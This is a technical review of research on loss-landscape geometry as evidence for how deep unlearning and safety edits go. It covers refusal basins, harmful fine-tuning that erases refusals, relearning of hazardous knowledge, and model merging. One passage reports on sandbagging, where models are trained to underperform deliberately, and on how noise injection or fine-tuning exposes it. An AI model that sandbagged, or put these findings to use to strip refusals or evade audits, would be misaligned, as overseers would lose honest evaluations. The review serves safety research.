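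*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) gives a result closer to an auditor's problem in its study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Training for flatness could speed up this change considerably but could not reliably cause it. In a two-layer ReLU model, the memorising and generalising solutions had exactly the same Hessian trace, so the trace could not distinguish the two mechanisms. The size of the weights could distinguish them once the training set was large enough.

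Transformers pose a further difficulty because they have symmetries other than rescaling, as *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes. For example, rotating the pair of weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Scale-adjusted sharpness allows only the first weight to change before the rotation, because the second is zero, but it allows both to change afterwards. The measured sharpness can therefore change even when the surrounding weights compensate for the rotation and the network computes the same function.

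Curvature is more useful for comparing two datasets within one model. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* analyses updates that lower the retain loss and raise the forget loss at the same time. Near the original minimum, an average step multiplies the distance already moved by

I − η(1−α)H_R + ηαH_F,

where I is the identity matrix, H_R and H_F are the Hessians on the retain and forget sets, η is the learning rate and α is the weight on forgetting. If the two Hessians are similar, their terms largely cancel and the weights stay near the minimum. If they differ, the forgetting term can push the weights out.

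### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a measure that does survive rescaling. It describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance for loss gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights, within a fixed neighbourhood of a minimum, whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c and the whole number m matter less as ε shrinks. The neighbourhood must be bounded because, as Dinh and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, the full low-loss region around a minimum has infinite volume. In the two-weight network, this region is a strip that extends infinitely along the curve ab = 1.

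The strip of weights with |ab − 1| < √ε is about 2√ε/√(a² + b²) wide, which is 1.4√ε near (1, 1) and 0.2√ε near (10, 0.1). Inside a small circle of fixed radius around each point, the strip has about the same length, so its area is proportional to ε^½ at both points and λ is ½. The sevenfold difference in width affects only the constant c.

If every direction changed the loss quadratically, λ would be half the number of weights, which is 1 here. It is only ½ because moving along the curve does not change the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes 2λ as the effective number of dimensions, and shows that very general changes of coordinates do not affect λ. In small networks learning modular addition, the paper's estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation.

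This invariance is also a limitation, because the LLC can miss differences in steepness. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = ½, even though the second rises a hundred times faster, while w⁴ has λ = ¼. Steepness matters for relearning, which takes steps of finite size, but the LLC describes the valley in the limit of a very small tolerance.

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a large model. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the usual estimator, which starts at the trained weights w* and takes a random walk. Each step combines a move down the gradient on a batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. The estimate is

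λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*),

where n is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the loss constrains the walk.

The steepness cancels out because noise moves the weights less far in a steep direction, but moving the same distance there raises the loss more. In a quadratic valley, each curved direction adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, however steep it is, and so contributes ½ to the estimate. Directions that leave the loss unchanged contribute nothing.

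Chen and Murfet prove, under certain assumptions, that these estimates barely respond to weak patterns in the data, and that β determines how weak a pattern they can detect. An estimate made on general text could therefore miss the few facts an edit was meant to remove.

Measuring the LLC on the forget set conflicts with the theory's assumption that w* is a minimum, because unlearning raises the forget loss on purpose. The sampling walk may then find weights with lower loss than w*, which could make the estimate negative. The walk also follows the gradient on the forgotten data, so it amounts to a noisy relearning attack kept near its starting point. This weakens the case for the LLC as a test that avoids running an attack.

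### What the coefficient shows about unlearned models

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Muhamed and Smith applied the LLC to small language models with 1, 8 and 28 million weights. The retain set was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the forget set was Harry Potter text. They compared gradient ascent, RMU and NPO.

Two refinements of the coefficient were calculated throughout unlearning. One measures the loss on a chosen dataset, so the forget and retain sets get separate values. The other lets only some weights vary, which gives a value for each layer.

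Gradient ascent lowered the LLC by a similar amount in every layer, which has been interpreted as indiscriminate damage. After RMU, the layers had similar LLCs on the forget set but still differed on the retain set. A jump in the LLC also made it possible to identify the layer where RMU had intervened. The differences between methods grew with model size.

A low LLC normally indicates a simpler solution, but the gradient-ascent result suggests that it can also indicate a damaged model. So an auditor can't treat a fall in the LLC as evidence of removal.

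Muhamed and Smith propose several scores based on these patterns, including how much the layers differ and how well they keep their ranking when a model unlearns and then relearns. They say the patterns can help predict how much general ability survives. Their main findings show which method was used and how selectively it acted, but not that the knowledge is gone. An auditor with the original model could also narrow down the edited layers by subtracting its weights from the edited model's.

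The work is preliminary: Muhamed and Smith presented it as a poster at a 2025 workshop, and even their largest model is hundreds of times smaller than the 8-billion-weight models common in unlearning research. Researchers still need to test whether either the coefficient or sharpness predicts recovery, ideally better than a simple score such as forget-set accuracy.

### Slow relearning is not removal

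High curvature can slow relearning even if an edit has removed nothing. Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step. If η is greater than 2/h, the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step and training diverges. The sharpest direction therefore limits the learning rate for the whole network.

At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, the largest curvature is 4, so the learning rate η must be below 0.5. At (10, 0.1) it is about 200, so η must be below 0.01. Suppose the network also has a third weight, with a curvature of 2, that must change for the network to relearn something. With η at half the limit, this weight halves its distance to the target in one step at (1, 1), but takes about 69 steps to do so at (10, 0.1). The rescaling changed neither the third weight nor the function the network computes.

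Rosati, Zeng and colleagues developed a defence based on this effect in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). They consider three ways to slow fine-tuning: trapping it in a bad local minimum, moving the starting weights further from the attacker's target, and raising the curvature. These correspond roughly to barriers, weight distance and sharpness. They argue that bad minima are rare and hard to find, and that pretrained models already start close to the solutions that fine-tuning is meant to find.

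That leaves curvature. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a bowl-shaped loss, the standard guarantee for getting within ε of the lowest loss requires about

D√(2h/ε)

steps, where D is the distance to the solution and h the largest curvature. Multiplying the curvature by 100 therefore makes this number ten times larger.

Rosati and colleagues found a way to greatly increase the curvature of a language model's loss while barely changing its outputs. They applied it to an unlearned Llama model that otherwise regained hazardous biology knowledge quickly. When they raised the curvature enough, fine-tuning broke the model before it could relearn that knowledge, at every learning rate they tried.

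The model resisted relearning even though the change had removed no knowledge, so its resistance did not show that the edit was deep. The model's loss landscape also became much sharper as the model became harder to fine-tune, which is the opposite of what the link between sharpness and shallow edits predicts.

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo this kind of defence by enlarging the model, and that the resources required grow only linearly with model size. They conclude that slowing training can help prevent accidental loss of safeguards but offers limited security against a determined attacker.

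In their tests of earlier defences, several edited models seemed to resist relearning at the lowest learning rate but recovered at higher ones, so testing at one rate is not enough. Models edited with sharpness-aware NPO recovered about as quickly as those edited with ordinary NPO at most of the rates tested. This weakens the evidence that smoothing the forget loss makes an edit durable, although the models and attacks differed from those in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

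### The optimiser can reverse the result

Sharpness that hinders learning under one optimiser can speed it up under another. Adam's first step changes every weight by about η, regardless of the size of its gradient. In the two-weight network, this changes the product ab by about η(a + b), which is 2η near (1, 1) and 10.1η near (10, 0.1). The sharper network therefore learns about five times faster, provided η is small enough to avoid overshooting.

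Rosati and colleagues similarly observed that, in real models trained with optimisers of this kind, moderate increases in curvature sometimes sped up training and only large increases made it fail.

Tran and Woo also designed their unlearning method around plain gradient descent. For this optimiser and a convex loss, they prove that

relearning delay ≤ (h_max / h_min) × (current forget loss − lowest possible forget loss),

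where h_max and h_min are the largest and smallest curvatures on the forget set. The delay is their total-error score for relearning. The noise they add is meant to raise the curvature ratio, and gradient ascent raises the forget loss.

The formula gives an upper limit on the delay, so raising the limit allows a longer delay but does not ensure one. The limit is also uninformative for networks with directions that leave the loss unchanged. In the two-weight network, h_min is zero at every solution, so the limit is infinite.

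Tran and Woo designed edits that slowed relearning in image classifiers, where they used gradient descent. The edits did not slow relearning in Stable Diffusion, where Tran and Woo used Adam because plain gradient descent could not train the model. In the classifiers, the methods ranked much the same across three learning rates.

In Stable Diffusion, adding noise, gradient ascent or both to two existing unlearning methods made the resulting models relearn faster in all six cases. Adding both lowered the delay score most, from 538 to 517 for one method and from 530 to 507 for the other.

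The differences are only about 4%. Tran and Woo suggest that Adam's dynamics explain the reversal, which fits the two-weight example, but their experiment can't isolate that cause because the task and type of model changed along with the optimiser. Relearning the same image classifiers with both optimisers would be a better test.

### Measuring the loss around an input

One way to avoid the problem of rescaled weights is to keep the weights fixed and vary the input. Networks that compute the same function have the same loss on every input, whatever the scale of their weights. *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson, 2026) uses this approach to detect traces of unlearning in language models.

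*REMIND* uses the distance between embeddings, the numerical representations of words, to create variants of a passage that are close to it in meaning. It then computes the model's loss on each variant. A small classifier uses these losses, and measures of how they vary, to label the passage as retained, forgotten or never seen.

Unlearned passages tended to lie on flat plateaus, where changing the wording had little effect on the loss. The loss curved much more sharply around retained and unseen passages, even when the two groups' losses on the original wording overlapped. The classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 82%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and it also worked on paraphrased passages.

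A reference model should respond to forgotten passages as it does to any others it was not trained on. The plateaus therefore suggest that the edited models differ from a reference model, and the plateaus could reveal which passages a developer tried to remove. They do not show whether the knowledge is still in the weights, because a plateau could come from suppressing an answer or from damaging the model's ability to process the passage.

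Measures that vary the input instead of the weights also depend on a choice of scale. Dinh and colleagues warn that transforming a network's inputs can change how steep its predictions appear, just as rescaling its weights can. For text, the result depends on which variants the embeddings place close to the original.

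## Refusal basins and the directions that leave them

The distance a model's weights can move before it stops refusing harmful requests is a coarser measure than curvature. The range of weight changes over which the model keeps refusing is its refusal basin, known in the literature as the safety basin. The basin's width depends heavily on direction, since the model keeps refusing after large random changes but stops after a tiny change in the wrong direction.

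### Random changes and the VISAGE score

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured refusal basins in four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They drew a random direction d and scaled it layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖,

where θᵢ is the vector of weights in layer i. At α = 0.1, the model θ + αd̂ therefore differs from the original by a tenth of each layer's length. This scaling also makes models whose weights differ in scale easier to compare. At each α, the researchers gave the model 80 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and counted the answers that contained no stock refusal phrase.

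The models refused as reliably as before when their weights stayed close to the original values, but refusals disappeared almost at once beyond a certain α. The basin had a similar shape when a separate model judged the answers or the requests came from a different dataset. It was wider in Llama-2 13B than in Llama-2 7B.

Sample answers from Llama-2 along one random direction show how its behavior changes near the edge of the basin. At α = −0.25, the model could still add up a company's spending over two years, but it also offered guidelines for creating and spreading viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused the virus request but could no longer do the sum. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced nonsense. Nonsense contains no refusal phrase, so counting refusal phrases scores it as a successful attack, and part of the measured edge therefore reflects a loss of general ability.

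Peng and colleagues summarise a basin with a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[100 − S(α)],

where S(α) is the percentage of harmful requests that succeed and α is drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. They average the result over three random directions. The definition counts only points where S is below 100, which, taken literally, makes the score insensitive to width. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it scores 100, and so does one whose refusals last until α = 0.4. The researchers themselves describe the score as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

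A model with a higher score is supposed to stay safer when someone fine-tunes it. Peng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models on harmful examples. The last four columns give the percentage of 520 harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | VISAGE | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
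| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

The order matches the prediction, but ten examples removed most refusals from both models, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Removing it cut an early Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8 with the weights unchanged.

The same researchers tracked Llama-2's weights as they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. Each pass over the data moved the model further from its original weights, and it ended outside the basin. When they added 100 safe examples, the model stayed inside the basin and kept refusing. Leaving the basin describes the failure more than it explains it, because a model that has stopped refusing is outside its refusal basin by definition.

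### Why the floor looks flat

Peng and colleagues reported that general ability, unlike refusal, declines gradually as the noise increases. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues found flat floors for maths, coding and general knowledge as well. They attribute the disagreement to scoring. They marked each answer right or wrong, and the flat floor disappears under likelihood-based scores.

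A model's refusals can weaken steadily without changing its pass-or-fail score. For example, noise might lower the probability a model gives to the first word of a refusal from 0.95 to 0.60. If the model always picks the most likely word, it still refuses and its score does not change, but the loss on that word rises from 0.05 to 0.51.

Chen and colleagues argue that the flat floor is more than a threshold effect. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, then put the same request to nine copies with noise added to their weights. All nine refused, but their wording varied. Each copy always chose the most likely token, so the noise must have changed some word choices, but it did not change whether the model refused. Refusal could still have a threshold of its own.

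Basins also grew with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had no clear basin. The 32-billion-parameter model's basin was almost twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

A few random directions might not represent a space with billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues used many samples to calculate a lower bound on the share of directions that leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score intact. They conclude with 99% confidence that this share is more than 90% at a noise scale of 0.01, and the bound falls to 65% at 0.02. These scales are hard to reconcile with the paper's raw scores, which show perfect safety only up to 0.001 and coding ability at zero by 0.006, so the shape of the basin is more trustworthy than its exact scale.

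The bound also says little about fine-tuning, which does not choose its direction at random.

### The worst direction and the directions of training

Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, the weight change that did the most damage while being the same length as a typical random change. In every model they tested, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted along this direction.

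Directions produced by fine-tuning lie between random directions and the worst directions. Chen and colleagues extended the straight line from Qwen2.5-7B to a fine-tuned version as far as they had gone in the random-direction experiments. The table lists the results alongside the distances moved in fine-tuning runs on the same data.

| Fine-tuning | Distance moved | Safety along that direction |
|---|---|---|
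| Benign: the developer's own long-context version | 152 | Held much as in random directions |
| Ordinary: Alpaca, a set of general instructions | 0.25 to 3.1 | Fell sooner |
| Adversarial: AdvBench requests with compliant answers | 0.071 | Collapsed quickly |

In the adversarial case, the model quickly learned to open its answers with "Sure, here is". Its maths, coding and general knowledge stayed intact, so this direction was close to the worst for safety but not for other abilities.

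Training data can produce a direction in which safety fails quickly even if it contains no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues also followed the gradient from a set of programming answers with hidden security flaws, and safety failed much sooner than along the gradient from secure answers to the same prompts. General knowledge survived for about the same distance in both directions. This may help explain why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

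These results also fit an early experiment from 2023, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples for five passes. According to Chen and colleagues, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The model is long out of date, but the experiment showed how little data an attacker needed.

Random noise with a scale of 0.003 moves a model with seven billion weights a distance of about 251 (0.003 × √7,000,000,000). Chen and colleagues count all three kinds of fine-tuning as inside the basin because they moved the weights less than this. But the adversarial run moved them only 0.071, about 1/3,500 as far as the noise, so a radius measured with random noise cannot serve as a safe distance for fine-tuning.

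Chen and colleagues do prove a guarantee that covers every direction. It applies to a model that adds fresh random noise of scale σ to its weights before answering. If this noisy model passes a fraction p of a safety test, and fine-tuning then moves its weights by a distance D, it will still pass at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee falls to 50% at a distance of only 0.0038. The adversarial run moved 18 times as far.

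A wider basin would strengthen the guarantee, but it would have to be far wider. To guarantee a 50% pass rate after the longer Alpaca run, the model would need to pass 90% of the test with noise of about 2.5 in every weight, and coding had already failed with noise of 0.006.

### Unequal widths

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment direction as the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of its unaligned base model. Refusals persisted through large weight changes along this direction but only through small ones along directions taken from harmful fine-tuning. The safe range along the alignment direction must end somewhere, because moving far enough backwards reaches the base model.

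AsFT uses this difference to protect refusals during fine-tuning. If ΔW is the weight change and C is the projection onto the alignment direction, it minimises

L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖².

AsFT's penalty discourages movement at right angles to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, of which between 0 and 20% were harmful. AsFT cut the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, with task accuracy almost unchanged at about 83%.

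The geometric explanation is less secure than the result. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful fine-tuning directions are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. But nearly all random directions in a space this large are too, and moving the model's weights a long way along those leaves its refusals intact, so being perpendicular cannot be what makes a direction harmful.

If C keeps only one direction, the penalty restrains almost every update, much like a limit on distance from the starting weights. The paper's closest comparison is with Lisa, an earlier method that also limits drift and left 14.5% of answers unsafe. Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways, so a plain distance penalty of matched strength would be a better control.

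### What width can reveal about depth

A wide refusal basin shows that refusals survive undirected damage to the weights. It may also be associated with slower forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with and without random noise in their weights, and the noise widened the basin. Later fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on text like the original training data by 0.40 in the model trained with noise and 0.55 in the model trained without it. This experiment measured general language ability, not refusals, and a wider basin could also preserve hazardous knowledge.

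The width of a refusal basin does not show whether the model's weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer. A model that keeps refusing under heavy noise may still hold the complete answer, or it may have been unable to answer anyway. Refusal training is shallow by design, so a wide basin makes refusals harder to disrupt but does not make the edit deeper.

A model's behavior beyond the edge of the basin can be more informative. Random noise cannot teach a model anything specific, so an ability that appears when noise disrupts a refusal was already there. Llama-2's virus guidelines at α = −0.25 are a weak example because they were too vague to show any expertise, with steps such as identifying the needs of the person you are trying to help.

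In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by adding noise to models' weights. They had prompted or fine-tuned the models to do badly on multiple-choice questions. Noise normally lowers a model's scores, but it could raise these models' scores considerably.

The test works only if the noise disrupts the underperformance before it disrupts the ability. For refusals, the order varies between models. Chen and colleagues found that the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general ability in Llama and Qwen, and clearly narrower only in Mistral. So if noise fails to reveal an ability, an auditor cannot conclude that it is absent.

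Later work gives some reason to prefer fine-tuning as a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team could not reliably identify models that another team had trained to underperform. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out these models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been.

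### How harmless training could bend towards danger

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training on unrelated data can disturb refusals because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path that training takes. Otherwise, such training should rarely disturb refusals that depend on only a few directions.

They measure harm as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. Near the aligned weights, a change Δθ causes harm of about

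½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each direction affects the model's output probabilities on safety prompts. With g as the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H as its Hessian, the argument has three conditions:

- A few sensitive directions account for nearly all of F.
- At the start, g has almost no component along those directions.
- Hg, which describes how the gradient turns as training proceeds, has a substantial component along them.

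After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second moves into them in proportion to t². Harm grows with the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

In a two-weight example, let x be a weight that the new task uses and y one that safety depends on, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy. Training starts at (0, 0), where the gradient has no y component, so only x begins to move. As x grows, the gradient gains a y component. After training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the harm is ½λy², it is then about λc²t⁴/8.

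The law is a lower bound that applies only to early training. It assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the main version of the proof assumes the original model matches the ideal safe answers exactly, though Springer and colleagues say weaker local conditions are enough. The loss of safety, which they describe as inevitable, is inevitable only if the third condition holds.

The second condition also has to hold very closely. If the first gradient has a small component ε along the sensitive directions, harm initially grows with t². The proven bound is uninformative until t exceeds about 2ε/γ, where γ is the strength of the bend. The approximation holds only for short training, so fourth-power growth may appear only in a narrow window, or not at all.

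The experiments test parts of the argument but not the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. Some concentration was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The sharp decline among the largest eigenvalues is still informative.

They then calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, from the weight changes produced by seven datasets. The score requires the fine-tuned weights, so it can be used to detect a problem before safety testing but not before training. With full fine-tuning, it mostly separated dangerous datasets from harmless ones, but it missed one set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. It also did not clearly track harm under LoRA, which trains only adapters.

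The harm varied with the data. On a scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B on 100 maths problems raised harmfulness from 1.11 to 1.38, while full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised it to 3.65. Fine-tuning on the maths problems with LoRA left harmfulness at 1.10. This last result shows that fine-tuning does not always cause measurable harm, but it does not refute the theory, because the bend may have been weak in that case.

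Springer and colleagues did not measure the bend because doing so takes too much computation. A test that needs less computation would be to save the model repeatedly during fine-tuning and plot harm against training time on logarithmic axes. The theory predicts a slope of about 4 early on, compared with 2 if fine-tuning overlapped directly with the sensitive directions.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect direct overlap. In five Llama and Qwen models, the weight directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. Safety could still depend on a few directions, since those directions could serve other purposes too. But the finding makes the second condition less plausible, because ordinary training would then push along the sensitive directions from the start. It also suggests that developers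 cannot protect refusals by blocking a few directions without hindering useful learning.

### Curvature that changes during training

The quartic argument treats the sensitivity of refusals as roughly constant over a short run, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found large changes in it in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, which reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples then raised that eigenvalue by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions.

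Consistent with Springer and colleagues, sensitivity was concentrated, with the leading direction accounting for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. But the safety-trained model was flatter overall, which does not fit the idea that refusals sit on a sharp ridge.

Changes in the model's confidence might explain much of this pattern. Guo and colleagues calculate their Fisher matrix from the gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Those gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain to refuse, so changes in how likely it is to refuse could cause both the flattening and the later sharpening, rather than result from them.

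Before fine-tuning, none of the harmful test requests succeeded against the safety-trained models. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 85.7% succeeded against a model trained on 256 safety examples, and 59.6% against one trained on 10,000. More than half still succeeded when the Alpaca examples chosen were those whose gradients conflicted least with safety.

The two Llama models also lost substantial general ability, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss as limited. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 52.5% in the first model and from 63.1% to 47.2% in the second. Qwen2.5-7B lost only three to five points, yet its refusals also collapsed, so general damage does not explain the whole effect.

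LoRA gave some protection at first. After 100 examples, it held the success rate to 24.5% in the first Llama model and 11.0% in the second. After 5,000 examples, the rates had risen to 58.8% and 31.2%. A method that keeps refusals inside their basin during a short run may therefore fail in a longer one.

### What remains when refusals fade

Guo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but disrupts the route from recognition to refusal. As evidence, they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state with the safety-trained model's at the point where the answer begins. Doing this after the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference in preference for refusing over complying.

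The state after the final layer already contains the results of every earlier layer, and little remains except to convert it into word probabilities. Replacing that state would restore most of the refusal wherever the damage had occurred, so the restoration does not show that the final layer caused the failure.

The speed of repair supports the idea more directly. Ten safety examples brought the success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This resembles a relearning test for refusals, but it lacks a comparison with a model that never had safety training.

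Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals without training. It cut the success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the first model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the second. This is weaker evidence, because a model can continue an apology as a refusal without having recognised the request as harmful.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested directly whether chat models still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained probes on the internal states of eight aligned chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage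 points.

The probes read each model's state at the end of the request and again at the last token before the answer. The table shows the median share of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests that remained, where 1 means no change.

| Probe and position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, end of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Original probe, just before answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
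| Retrained probe, just before answer | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original probe for request length, just before answer | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the separation between the states for harmful and harmless requests remained between 0.97 and 1.13 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer, the states for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. Models whose compliance had risen more tended to have lost more separation at that point (rank correlation −0.87).

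Some of this loss is not specific to safety, since a probe for whether a request was long or short also lost accuracy just before the answer (last row). But the loss for harmfulness tracked refusals much more closely. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusals had lost more separation than every version whose refusals were preserved.

The results at the end of the request were near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless test requests came from different sources. On requests from sources the probes had not seen, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Recognition was still better preserved at the end of the request, but it was no longer fully intact there.

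The results broadly support the idea of a disrupted route but cast doubt on where the disruption occurs. In the models Cao and colleagues studied, the separation began to shrink between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, well before the final layer. They make no causal claim, because a probe can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it.

A model's continued ability to recognize harmful requests is also not evidence that the safety edit survived. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that base models separate harmful from harmless requests before any safety training. Safety training mainly adds a link from that recognition to a refusal, and that link is the part that fades. Recognizing a harmful request also differs from knowing how to carry it out, which these probes do not measure.

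The model's state just before it answers may be more useful for monitoring refusals than the width of a basin. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, half of the separation had gone after 25 of 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. An auditor can measure the separation by running the model once on each request, without generating an answer or plotting a landscape. But the measure can only rank fine-tuned versions of the same model. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42–50% of the separation although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3-32B whose compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points kept 57–76%.

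## What model merging shows about safety edits

Model merging combines the weights of related models without further training. Merging alone cannot show whether a safety edit is shallow. It can remove a model's refusals or restore them, which suggests that the edit is a removable addition to an otherwise unchanged model, but developers can add and remove genuine skills in the same way.

### Averaging weights and adding differences

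The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings. The average of all 72 models classified 80.0% of test images correctly, slightly fewer than the best single model (80.4%), but it did better on unusual kinds of image (51.5% against 47.8%). The researchers also built an average by adding models one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. This average reached 81.0% on ImageNet. The selection step excludes models that ended up in a different basin, which can happen when the learning rate is high.

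Task arithmetic works with differences between models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus its parent's:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_parent.

They then build a new model with weights θ + λτ. A positive λ adds the skill and a negative λ subtracts it.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested task vectors for eight image-recognition tasks, such as reading traffic signs. Adding two of these vectors to CLIP gave a model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately on each task. Subtracting a vector cut the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change of the same size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left target accuracy at 60.9%.

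Whether merging works depends on the shape of the loss between the models. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1. Averaging models at 0.9 and 1.1 gives w = 1, where the loss is lower than at either. Averaging the two zero-loss models, at 1 and −1, gives w = 0, where the loss is 1, because a ridge separates them.

To add two skills, each task's loss must also be nearly flat along the other task's vector. Put the parent at (0, 0), and let fine-tuning on task A move it to (1, 0) and fine-tuning on task B move it to (0, 1). Let the losses be

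L_A = (x − 1)² + cy² and L_B = (y − 1)² + cx².

Adding both vectors gives (1, 1), where each loss equals c. If c is 0.01, the merged model does both tasks almost perfectly. If c is 4, it does both worse than the parent, whose losses are 1. The vectors are at right angles in both cases, so a right angle does not prevent interference.

Subtracting A's vector gives (−1, 0), where L_A rises from 1 to 4 and L_B rises from 1 to 1 + c. Subtraction therefore works only when the loss is steep for the unwanted task and flat for everything else. Real models only approximate this, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that aggressive subtraction often makes a language model less fluent.

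### Adding refusals back

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used task arithmetic to repair refusals that ordinary fine-tuning had weakened. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with 100 harmful questions, then subtracted the compliant model's weights from the original's. The result is a safety vector s, which points from compliance to refusal. They added half of it to models fine-tuned for other purposes:

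θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + 0.5s.

The table gives percentages for two models in which fine-tuning updated all the weights. Before fine-tuning, the chat model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the harmful questions and scored 22.7% on maths and 11.6% on coding.

| Fine-tuned for | Unsafe answers before repair | Unsafe answers after repair | Task score before repair | Task score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
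| Maths | 12.9 | 1.8 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| Coding | 27.0 | 3.9 | 18.3 | 17.7 |

The safety vector came from some of the same questions, but the repair also worked on three other collections of questions, where the average share of unsafe answers fell from 9.2% to 1.5%. It worked less well on models fine-tuned with adapters, where the same average fell from 18.6% to 5.1%.

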